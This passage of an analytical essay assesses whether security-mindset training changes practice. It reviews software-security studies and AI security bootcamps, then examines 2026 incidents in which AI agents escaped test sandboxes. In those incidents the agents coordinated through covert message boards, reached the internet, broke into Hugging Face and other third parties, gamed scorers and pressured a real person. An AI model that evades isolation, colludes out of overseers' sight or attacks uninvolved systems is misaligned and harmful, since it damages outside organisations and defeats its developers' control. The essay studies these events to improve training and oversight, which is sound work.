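On the other hand, a second login step was already standard advice in 2017, and the agency had not followed it here despite complying with the official standards. The course plausibly prompted it to act within weeks, even if it mainly gave experienced people an occasion to propose what many of them already knew. In that case, the result would be a reason for an AI company to schedule the exercise regularly, but weaker evidence that a course can teach people to see dangers for which no standard advice exists.

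### When people learn but the work stays the same

The clearest disappointing result comes from *Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017), a study of one software group. Outside consultants attacked the group's product, reported the flaws they found and taught the developers about security. The lessons used the group's own product, so the developers did not have to work out how to apply an unrelated example. The developers understood security better afterwards, but they went on building software as before.

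The group handled the consultants' findings through its existing routine of fixing defects to stabilise the product. This removed the reported flaws but did not change the earlier stage, when developers planned and built new features and security remained intangible to them. The developers were also under pressure to add functions, and their usual way of dividing up work did not accommodate a goal like "make it more secure".

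The consultants' job was to challenge the developers and teach them about flaws in the product without advising them on how to reorganise their work. Poller and colleagues found that the group's members acknowledged an unmet need for change but defended the structure that prevented it. That structure presumably served them well for everything else their employer asked of them.

An AI company could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose a red team finds that a model has learned to cheat in one training environment. The team responsible for that environment repairs it before the release, and everyone learns something about reward hacking. But if the company still judges environments by how quickly they raise a benchmark score, the next one may have the same kind of flaw.

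Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, reached a similar conclusion from a year-long study at a major software vendor. A penetration test, in which experts look for ways into a product as an attacker would, made the developers more aware of security. Lasting change was harder where nobody, such as a dedicated stakeholder, represented security in the organisation's normal discussions. The consultant also pointed out problems but offered few solutions, whereas each trainee in New York finished the exercise with a plan. The two papers share three authors and describe very similar events, so they should not count as two independent failures. They do show how a course can teach successfully without changing the product's design.

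### Workshops without a security expert

In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues tried to get better results with much less expertise. They knew of these earlier disappointments and expected a single event to achieve little. They interviewed 15 professionals who had helped software teams with security, and concluded that a trainer should convince developers that security matters and then let them choose their own measures.

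Three development teams each attended six hours of workshops over three months. The teams first played a game about choosing which security improvements to pay for. They then listed threats to their own product and ways to reduce them, and later had follow-up meetings that served mainly as reminders. The facilitator was not a security expert and spent about 15 hours on each team. Each team spent between 24 and 58 person-hours in the sessions.

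One team worked at a company of about 50 people, whose product held sensitive management data for large organisations. Its developers had thought security meant improving the code they wrote themselves. In the workshops they realised that their customers competed with one another, so one might want to read another's data. They began checking user permissions more carefully, and added a tool that looks for known flaws in the outside components they used. They also started studying common types of web flaw one at a time. One group appointed a secret "saboteur" to plant flaws in the code and see whether reviewers caught them.

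The team at a tiny non-profit that gave young people work experience in programming started with almost no security knowledge and changed more. The third team, at a long-established multinational, made no changes that the researchers could attribute to the workshops. Its members already knew a good deal about security, though some said they now talked about it more.

A year later, the researchers spoke again to the leaders of the first two teams. At the software company, the component checks had become a normal part of development, even though the team had never managed to clear every warning. The team had stopped studying common flaws because it lacked time to deal with what people found. The sabotage exercise had ended too, after colleagues accused someone of being the saboteur over a genuine mistake. The non-profit had expanded its efforts. Every new student did a threat modelling exercise,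 and the form for code reviews included security.

In these two teams, most of the practices that lasted were ones the team had built into a tool, a form or the induction of newcomers. Those that lapsed depended on someone organising them again every few weeks. This suggests that a company should worry more about whether a course lastingly changes how a team works than about whether each graduate remembers it. However, nobody measured whether the non-profit's reviewers still looked hard for flaws when they ticked the box.

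Weir and colleagues overstate their results when they claim to have proved that such workshops improve security in the long term. Their evidence from a year later consists of what two team leaders told them, and they acknowledge that they did not verify whether the software became more secure. The multinational team, which had gained least, did not reply to the request for another interview.

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, later ran a larger trial with 88 developers in eight organisations. This time, members of each organisation led the three workshops after an hour or two of preparation, and the workshops took about five hours in total. In one workshop, participants answered the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" about their current project. They then placed coloured dots beside the threats they thought most likely and most damaging, and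 concentrated on the four or so rated worst.

The last workshop addressed a problem that the developers in Poller and colleagues' study could not overcome. It taught developers to make the case for security to product managers, meaning whoever decides what the developers spend their time on. Earlier work had suggested that product managers find it hard to weigh the risk of a disaster against the benefit of a new feature, so the developers practised describing each security fix as an improvement. One web company offered security in gold, silver and bronze packages, and asked clients ten questions to work out which one they needed.

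Two of the eight groups were assessing threats before the workshops, and six were doing so about three months later. Cooperation with product managers over security improved markedly in four groups and somewhat in two others. These results come from interview statements, which the researchers rated from 0 (practice not mentioned) to 4 (practice established). Two researchers rated the interviews separately and at first agreed only slightly. They discussed their differences and rated everything again, after which their agreement on these two practices was substantial. They then used the higher of the two ratings. They could not check whether the lists of threats were complete or accurate, so the trial shows that groups adopted threat assessment but not whether they became good at it.

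Capabilities researchers would also need a different opening question, because "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" only works when there is a culprit, and there may be none when a reward is badly designed.

### What phishing exercises can show

Far more employees receive training against phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or plant malicious software, than attend a threat modelling class. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large, long-term study of warnings on emails and embedded training. In embedded training, an employer sends imitation phishing emails and gives a lesson to anyone who falls for one. Some of the study's findings contradict earlier research and popular industry practice, so the popularity of these exercises is poor evidence that they work.

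Even a definite result about phishing training would be a poor guide to teaching engineers to attack their own designs, because the tasks differ. An employee judges an email in seconds, among dozens of others, and looks for a stranger's trick of a known kind, while an engineer may spend days on a design looking for their own mistake, which may be of a kind that has no name yet. If phishing training failed completely, it could be because busy people can't stay alert to rare events in a crowded inbox, which would matter less in a scheduled design review.

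*Phishing in Organizations* is more useful on attention. It found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails over time, that their reports exposed phishing quickly, and that the reporting system took little effort to run. So attention to security does not have to fade at work. Reporting may have lasted partly because it is quick and easy. Frequent exercises that interrupt people's work may tire them instead.

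This kind of reporting can succeed even if most people notice nothing. If a phishing email reaches 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of spotting and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If only three people understand a training environment well enough to spot its flaw, and each has the same 5% chance, the figure is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. An organisation can therefore catch phishing emails even if individuals are not very vigilant, but it needs much more vigilance from the few people who know a particular training environment. It could also show the design to more people. An easy way to report doubts about the environment would help with this, provided that someone had time to look into the reports.

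### Time and authority to act

Employees can ignore a fraudulent email without a manager's permission, but most of the other changes in these studies required someone to approve the work or give up time for it. Whether that happened varied widely between studies.

In New York the agency's leaders invited staff to take part during working hours, and five of the 25 trainees held leadership posts. Within a week of their individual sessions, six trainees had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which the staff worked through in two-week periods. The leaders later formally adopted the board for managing the agency's projects. Even with this support, lack of time was a more common obstacle than lack of understanding. Of the five trainees who were not using the method after a month, four said they had been too busy with urgent tasks.

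At the software company in Weir and colleagues' first trial, two practices had different results even though the team and the training were the same. Checking components became routine, and the team replaced faulty ones in one of the next releases, depending on what else it had to do. Developers also found problems through regular study of common flaws, but the company's plans didn't allow for fixing them, and eventually the developers stopped looking. A company that trains researchers to find flaws should expect the same unless it also sets aside time for repairs, because people whose findings are repeatedly ignored may stop looking for more.

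In the later trial, results varied with who led the workshops. The table shows the average change on the researchers' 0-to-4 scale.

| Workshop leader | Groups | Change in threat assessment | Change in cooperation with product managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Security specialist | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Developer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weir and colleagues suggest that line managers may be better at running meetings and have more power to introduce new methods. The pattern fits elspood's experience of how much leaders' support matters. But there were only eight groups, and other differences between them could explain the gap. The two groups with the least security experience, both led by line managers, also improved a great deal. The groups led by security specialists already assessed threats, so they had little room to improve on that measure. Surprisingly, having a product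 manager among the participants made almost no difference to cooperation with product managers afterwards.

Comparing these organisations also requires caution. Managers who let researchers in and release staff for training are probably more supportive than most. Support may also be partly a result of the training's success, because a course that goes well can win over doubtful managers. Still, the detailed accounts all describe people who could say what needed to change but lacked the time or power to change it. The interviews with machine learning developers had already suggested that lack of knowledge was only one of several obstacles. These studies add cases in which a trainer supplied the knowledge and the other obstacles still prevented change.

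An AI company might try to win its managers' support as the developers studied by Weir and colleagues did, by presenting security as something customers want. This should work well for protecting customers' data or stopping attackers from manipulating a product, but it looks less promising for catastrophic risk. The developers in the eight organisations came up with 50 selling points for security, such as offering customers advice or beating competitors, and only two were about avoiding a disaster. The workshop's instructions were to list positive benefits, which partly explains the low number. But a customer choosing between AI models also has little reason to pay extra to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

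The same developers also cited external rules as a motive, about as often as they cited customers who valued security. One said that clients who had been through a card payment audit would go to great lengths to avoid another. Where customers will not pay for a precaution, such a rule could give managers a reason to set aside time for it.

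## Programmes that teach security to people in AI

Several organisations run courses that combine security and AI. Most are for AI safety researchers who want to learn security, or for security professionals who want to learn about AI. Capabilities researchers could have applied to a few of them. But none seems to have been designed for people who build frontier models, and no organiser seems to have reported how many such people attended.

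| Programme | Intended students | Date and length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | AI safety researchers and engineers | August 2025, 4 weeks |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | People who want to use security skills in AI safety | No date given, 2 to 6 weeks |
| AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop, Berkeley | Security professionals | November 2024, 1 day |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | Security professionals | April 2026, 7 days |
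| AI Security Bootcamp, Las Vegas | Security professionals | 2026, 7 days |
| Loyola University Chicago workshops | AI practitioners, software engineers, security professionals | 2024 and 2025, 12 evenings, then 6 |
| Trail of Bits course | Security engineers, machine learning engineers, IT staff | 2024 |
| University of Warwick bootcamp | Academics, industry researchers, government staff | 2026, 8 weeks |

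Most of these details come from announcements, so some of the courses may have changed or never taken place. The London bootcamp and the Loyola workshops did run.

### The AI Security Bootcamp

The organisers of the AI Security Bootcamp hoped that participants would leave with "a well-practiced security mindset" (Gade, Michelfeit and Li, 2025, *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*). The four-week course in London had 20 places for AI safety researchers and engineers who were new to security. Open Philanthropy supported the programme, and the organisers offered to cover participants' expenses.

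The first part of the curriculum covered cryptography, the Linux operating system and network protocols. The second part was about the infrastructure that AI systems run on, including containers and supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before it reaches the victim. The third part covered attacks on the models themselves, such as copying a model or planting a trojan, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Each day was to begin with a lecture or a close look at a real vulnerability, and participants would then spend most of their time programming in pairs. In an optional final week, they could build a defence, reproduce a well-known attack under controlled conditions, or try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

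Most of this training is practice in ordinary paranoia, but some of it could help people question their own assumptions. Gade and colleagues wanted applicants who enjoy working out how a system behaves beneath the simplified picture its users see. Someone who has spent a day learning how containers work should be less likely than the developer in Ladish and Heim's example to trust one to hold a dangerous model.

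Applicants filled in a form, took a simple coding test and talked to one of the organisers. They needed experience with deep learning and Python, and had to care about AI safety, but a background in security was optional. A capabilities researcher who cared about safety could have met these criteria. But few people with a full-time job at an AI company can leave it for a month, so the month-long format probably excluded more capabilities researchers than the criteria did.

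The organisers planned the second edition, in Singapore, for a different audience. The seven-day course was for 10 to 12 security professionals with at least five years' experience, who did not need to know any machine learning beforehand. Participants would write a threat model for an AI deployment on the first day, then attack and defend the deployment over the following days. Later sessions covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), the design of sandboxes that confine AI agents, theft of model weights, data centres, and AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it worked against its developers. Applicants completed a short work exercise and a 30-minute interview.

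There may also have been a third edition. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a seven-day AI Security Bootcamp in Las Vegas, again for experienced security professionals, with a deadline of 21 June 2026. The host is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk. The organisers do not seem to have published results for any edition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the London participants acquired the mindset they were promised.

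The course became much smaller when it moved to security professionals. Four working weeks for 20 people in London come to about 400 days of participants' time, compared with at most 84 in Singapore. The smaller course may make sense if experienced people need only the part about AI, as 80,000 Hours' advice suggests. But the organisers may have had other reasons, such as limited funding or experienced professionals being unable to take a month off. The Singapore dates also suited people attending two security conferences there. Without results from London, the change is not evidence that AI researchers were poor students.

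The advertised subjects also changed. The London course covered conventional security and attacks on models, while the Singapore course added misalignment, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and ways to detect this. So the material closest to catastrophic risk was offered to people who do not train models. Graduates who join an AI company might become the security "champions" that elspood found so useful in software teams. But they would still depend on capabilities researchers to tell them about a new reward function before training starts, and a researcher who has never learned to doubt a reward function may see no reason to mention it.

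### The AI Security Forum

The AI Security Forum, a non-profit project, offers a longer course for people moving into security from AI safety. *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes the course as free, lasting two to six weeks and requiring no security background. Each day covers one kind of vulnerability and a measure against it. The day usually starts with a famous incident in which the measure was missing, and participants then spend most of the day implementing it in a lab.

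The first day covers threat modelling with attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the possible ways of reaching it. The example is the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target. On the second day, participants learn that a compromised computer can give false reports about its own condition, so a separate piece of hardware is needed to verify it. This lesson might transfer unusually well to AI research, because a researcher who asks a model about its aims, or reads the reasoning it writes down, is also relying on a report from the system under suspicion. No trusted chip can verify a model's aims, but it would be useful for the researcher to notice that this check is missing.

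The weakness of this format for capabilities researchers is that the organisers choose each incident to illustrate a particular measure, so participants already know the measure would have helped. A researcher designing a new training method has to find the danger before an incident occurs, and there may be no known measure against it. The course could add a day on which participants examine a system with no known history of failure and identify what its safety depends on.

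AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop* was for experienced security practitioners rather than people in AI. The one-day event, planned for Berkeley in November 2024 and limited to between 20 and 40 people, introduced them to the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and to organisations where they might work on preventing one. It was meant to recruit them to this work, not to teach them security.

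The AI Security Forum's larger meetings bring in people from AI companies. The forum says about 150 people attended a meeting in Washington in 2025, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, who may have been mostly security and policy staff. The programme of another meeting, for about 200 people in Las Vegas in August 2025, included an hour-long tabletop exercise led by a security engineer from Anthropic, in which participants simulated the decisions of AI laboratories and governments.

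Another session in Las Vegas was closer to capabilities researchers' daily work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, led an hour-long discussion of the threats from using AI agents to do AI research. According to the AI Security Forum's programme, such agents have access to secret algorithms, model weights and vast computing power, which developers hesitate to give to human employees they have not vetted. A company could easily hold a similar session for a research team, using the team's own agents as the example. The session might lead the team to remove a badly chosen permission, though an hour is too short to form a habit.

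### Courses open to people who build models

Some commercial and university courses are partly intended for machine learning engineers. Trail of Bits' *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings* (2024) advertises the security consultancy's course for security engineers, machine learning engineers and IT staff. The company created the course after noticing gaps in the knowledge of its clients' security teams, and it covers the security of AI systems on conventional computers. The University of Warwick advertised an eight-week bootcamp for 2026 at a fee of £3,000, and invited applications from research scientists and AI practitioners, including those at AI developers. Of all the programmes, this one comes closest to appealing directly to capabilities researchers, though they would have shared the class with lawyers, policy analysts and defence researchers.

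Only the Loyola programme has published test results. *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of it. The first consisted of 12 two-hour evening workshops over six months in 2024, and the second covered the same material in six weekly workshops in early 2025. Each workshop combined a lecture or panel with a lab. In the labs, participants attacked and defended image classifiers, measured bias in datasets, and set up controls on who could use a model.

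Attendance was a serious problem. Only 5 of the 26 people recruited for the first version of the programme finished, and 11 of the 30 recruited for the second. Nazari and colleagues see the higher completion rate as evidence that a short course suits working professionals better, but a difference between 19% and 37% in groups this small could easily be chance. Their abstract gives a total of 78 participants, although the two enrolment figures add up to 56.

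The test results are even more limited. In the second version, 19 people took a test at the start and five took one at the end. The average score on 15 questions about the security of AI rose from 20% to 56%. The five people at the end scored 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14, a total of 42. They probably learned something, but the averages don't prove it. The 19 people scored about 57 in total at the start, so the five could already have scored 42 between them, although that would be an extreme coincidence. People who already know a subject are often more likely to finish a course on it, so part of the rise may be due to who stayed. Nazari and colleagues could have checked for this by reporting how much each of the five had improved.

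These participants were also unlike the staff of a frontier laboratory. Nobody in the second group claimed to be an expert in AI, 43% called themselves beginners, and some did not know how to unzip a file. Frontier researchers would find the lab exercises easier, but they have even less free time. At New York City Cyber Command, staff learned threat modelling during working hours, and all 25 trainees finished. An AI company that wants its researchers to complete a course should probably also hold it during working hours.

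### Inside AI companies

AI companies publish a good deal about how they test their models, but much less about how they train the researchers who build them. New employees presumably get the usual workplace security training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they also practise threat modelling on the environments they use to train models.

An exercise that Anthropic researchers described in 2025 shows what such practice could look like. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model. Three identified the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

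The exercise was designed to test methods of auditing a model, and the researchers did not measure whether participants became better at noticing flaws in their own work. The teams also knew to look for something wrong, which made a large difference in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Still, the exercise shows that a company can plant a realistic flaw of the kind that matters for catastrophic risk, keep it secret from skilled colleagues and score the result. Repeating it with training environments instead of finished models would test the skill that capabilities researchers need.

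### Talking to machine learning researchers

In early 2022, the researcher Vael Gates approached AI researchers directly, rather than waiting for them to apply to a course, and interviewed 97 of them about the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose most of them because they had papers at two major machine learning conferences, so they were much closer to capabilities researchers than the typical bootcamp applicant is. In a follow-up some months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

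These would be large effects for a one-hour conversation, but the follow-up relied on what people reported about themselves to someone they had met. It also had no comparison group, and some people might have changed their minds in those months anyway. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because both have the same weaknesses. More than three times as many people reported changing their beliefs as reported changing what they did. Doing something new at work could also mean reading a paper, which demands much less than checking one's own reward function for flaws.

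The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when many researchers had hardly encountered these arguments. Most have heard them by now, so similar conversations would probably change fewer minds. They might still be a good way to find volunteers for a course, or to ask researchers what training they would accept.

### What the published outcomes measure

Programmes in this field that publish results mostly report participants' opinions and careers. ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety work, publishes unusually detailed results. The 27 participants in its sixth edition, in September 2025, rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. Their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4, and four had full-time work in the field lined up. BlueDot says it has trained about 5,000 people across its courses, which also cover biosecurity,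 and that about 1,000 graduates are in jobs it considers high-impact.

These measures are reasonable for programmes that want to bring people into a field, but they would be poor measures of a course in security mindset. Enjoyment could even be misleading. Looking for a flaw that invalidates a year of your own work is not much fun, so an organiser who wants high ratings may have participants attack other people's systems instead.

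Self-ratings of skill have a different problem, which some of ARENA's participants pointed out. Before a course, people may not know how much there is to learn. Someone might rate their ability to find flaws at 6 out of 10, realise in the first week that 3 would have been more accurate, and finish the course at a true 6. Their ratings would show no improvement. Someone who learned only ordinary paranoia might go from 6 to 9 and appear to have gained more. ARENA's participants still reported large improvements, for example from 4.2 to 7.0 in their confidence at evaluating language models, but these ratings don't reliably measure how much their skill improved.

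Participants' career moves after a programme depend heavily on whom it admits. ARENA chose 31 people from about 280 applicants, and favoured those likely to work on safety rather than on general AI development. Many of them would probably have found jobs in the field without the course. Career moves cannot measure success with capabilities researchers, because the aim is for them to stay in the same job and do it differently. By ARENA's standard, a researcher who returned to an AI company after the course would count as a failure, even if they prevented a disaster there.

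### A better test

A company, or several together, could test a security course by planting flaws in the participants' experimental set-ups. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would take the course at once. The others would take an equally long course on something unrelated, such as statistics, and get the security course after the trial. It would be better to assign whole teams than individuals, because teammates will tell one another what they learned.

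Over the following weeks, an engineer who did not know which teams had taken the security course would introduce flaws into the researchers' training environments, one at a time. The engineer might give an agent permission to edit its own tests, or leave the answers to some tasks in a file the agent could read. The score would be the share of flaws that researchers reported without being asked to look for any. The engineer would also count false alarms and the time spent on them.

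Six months later the engineer would plant a second set of flaws, some of kinds the course had covered and others of kinds it had never mentioned. If the trained teams did better only on the familiar kinds, they would have learned only to spot the flaws they were taught. An advantage on the unfamiliar kinds would be the first good evidence that a course can teach capabilities researchers a lasting security mindset.

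The number of participants would have to be larger than in a simple experiment, because results from the same person or team tend to resemble one another. Suppose each team has *n* members and each member faces *k* flaws. If two results from the same person have a correlation of *r*, and two results from different members of a team have a correlation of *s*, then a team provides as much information as

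*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r* + (*n* − 1)*ks*)

independent results. With five members, three flaws each, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, this is 15 / 2.8, or about 5.4. The 80 or so independent results per group needed to detect a rise from 20% to 40% would therefore take about 15 teams, or 75 people, in each group. The correlations are guesses, and a short pilot could replace them with measurements.

One danger of planting flaws in real work is that a model that learns to cheat in a sabotaged environment might go on cheating elsewhere. The trial should therefore use small models on isolated computers, and the engineer should remove every flaw before anyone relies on the results. Researchers would have to agree in advance to take part, without knowing when or where the flaws would appear. Knowing that there would be flaws might make both groups more watchful than usual and hide some of the course's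 effect, though the extra watchfulness should fade over six months. Managers should not see individual scores, and the organisers should watch for the kind of false accusation that ended the saboteur game in Weir and colleagues' study.

Bootcamps could start with a cheaper study. An organiser with twice as many suitable applicants as places could choose participants by lottery, and later test both groups on finding flaws in the same set of environments. With 20 people in each group and one flaw per person, a single course would have less than a one in three chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of people who find their flaw. Four courses that pooled their results from the same test would have about an 80% chance.

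## What the AI laboratory incidents of 2026 show

During tests by several companies in 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, which nobody had intended. These incidents are closer than any experiment or bootcamp to the dangers that training in security mindset is meant to reduce, because decisions by staff at frontier companies led to them. But the evidence consists of case reports, most of which the companies wrote about themselves. A case report can show which assumption failed and who could have questioned it, but not how often a trained person would have questioned it.

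### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into parts of its systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI gave the fullest account in a technical report in August. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used this service to leave each other messages and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then searched for answers to the test and eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

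The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent tried to break into the package service to get the files, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and others began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet.

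The people who built those tasks could have asked what a persistent agent would do if it had no legitimate way to finish. Capabilities researchers were best placed to ask this, and training in security mindset should make asking it a habit. The same question applied to ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The designers could have given agents a safe way to give up instead of removing all the unsolved tasks, since a hard test needs some of them. OpenAI now says it is training its models to give up safely.

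Breaking into Hugging Face earned the agents nothing, so even a designer who looked for ways to cheat might have missed it. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Many already had the answer the scorer required, but they had read online about a stricter version of the scoring and believed that OpenAI used it. A threat model for a training environment therefore has to cover what an agent might believe about its reward as well as how it earns one.

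Staff later noticed warning signs, but this made little difference. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

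These employees monitored and investigated, in the terms Schoenmakers and colleagues drew from their interviews, but they evaluated their findings incorrectly. OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alarm may have seemed normal. If so, it would have helped to write down before the test what a real containment failure would look like.

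On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They removed a login that many workloads shared, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. But the response leaders did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and other responders had linked it to ExploitGym in June. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

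This repair resembles the work of the programmer in Yudkowsky's password example, who keeps finding new places to hide the key. The isolation still depended on the package service having no further flaws that the agents could find. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, so its remaining flaws no longer mattered there. Someone with full security mindset might have suggested this on 5 July, but they would also have needed the authority to keep the tests switched off while engineers found another way to supply software.

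When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI does not mention anyone asking at that point whether the intruder was one of its own models. It linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July, after a separate alarm.

### Tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during these tests. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies before release, built the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding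 between the two companies. In one test the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

The tests relied on the false assumption that the connection was closed. Anyone at either company who prepared or approved the tests could have asked how they knew this, and checking would have been easy. Kohno's students had to state every guess they made about a product. If the two companies had kept a similar list of their assumptions, with the name of whoever had verified each one, they would probably have noticed that nobody had verified this one.

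The false statement in the instructions also made the error more dangerous, because it led Claude to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. Removing an assumption in this way is a small example of the harder half of security mindset.

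Anthropic began a review to look for problems on 23 July, saw suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The code reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues had likewise found many more flaws when they were told to look for them.

Reading more transcripts would have been an inefficient way to catch the problem earlier. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved an attack on a real organisation. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 15,000 for a 50% chance. Testing the connection before the runs began would have taken much less work.

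Irregular's part in this is some evidence against expecting security training to prevent such errors. The firm says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers usually check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but that they missed the real website because of "human oversight". These engineers design attacks for a living, so they presumably have far more practice in adversarial thinking than a course could give an AI researcher. They had imagined in detail how a disloyal employee might steal a company's data, but not that their own test might attack an uninvolved third party. Still, nobody outside the firm knows how many similar errors its staff have prevented.

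Meta and Google have disclosed much less. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then broke into another company's systems and changed them. Google also traced its incident to a wrongly configured test environment. These accounts do not give enough detail to show who could have questioned the set-up. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its models had done something similar in an Irregular test. Irregular worked for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so their incidents in its tests should not count as three independent failures.

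In other cases, the internet access was deliberate. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model access to the live internet for a hacking test. The model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software, and Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Network checks would not have helped, because the network was working as intended.

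A less dramatic case may be better for a course. On 18 July a small Claude model was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. Whoever set up the exercise seems to have assumed that example tasks on live pages would be harmless. Questioning that assumption takes the kind of curiosity that made Schneier think about posting ants to strangers, and requires no technical knowledge.

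### The causes the companies name

The table sorts the causes of the two best-documented cases into four kinds. "Stated" means a company involved named the cause, and "inferred" means it gave only the facts.

| Cause | Attack on Hugging Face | Claude in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | Not the main cause, since agents exploited unknown flaws | Stated: open internet connection |
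| Untested assumption about isolation | Inferred: OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but perhaps not against agents that shared discoveries | Stated: Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence |
| Missing monitoring | Stated: monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests | Stated: Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, afterwards |
| Time pressure | Inferred at most: tests resumed two days after responders found the takeover | Inferred at most: Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests |

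The cause the companies agree on most clearly is missing monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident.

The evidence that time pressure contributed to the incidents is weak. Irregular mentions short timelines only as background, and OpenAI does not say why it resumed testing so soon. Anthropic comes closest to naming haste as a cause, though in training rather than testing. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It suspects that the flaws it missed made its models more willing to take harmful actions to complete a task, and so contributed to the incidents.

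To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would, so it doesn't show how much damage a few of them do. But it strengthens the case for teaching the people who build environments to look for flaws, since their mistakes can affect a model's behaviour long after it has trained in those environments.

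### What the companies changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It restricted internet access across its research computers and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. It also promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, responders must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity of 27 June was real, so under such a rule the people on call would probably have had to stop the test then, whatever they thought of the activity.

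Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It built an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. Outside testers must now check the network before every test, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as part of an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Researchers also rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security. This may have taught some of them more about security than a bootcamp could, as years of immersion did for the development manager at the medical equipment company. But Anthropic describes it as a way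 to get work done and does not report what anyone learned.

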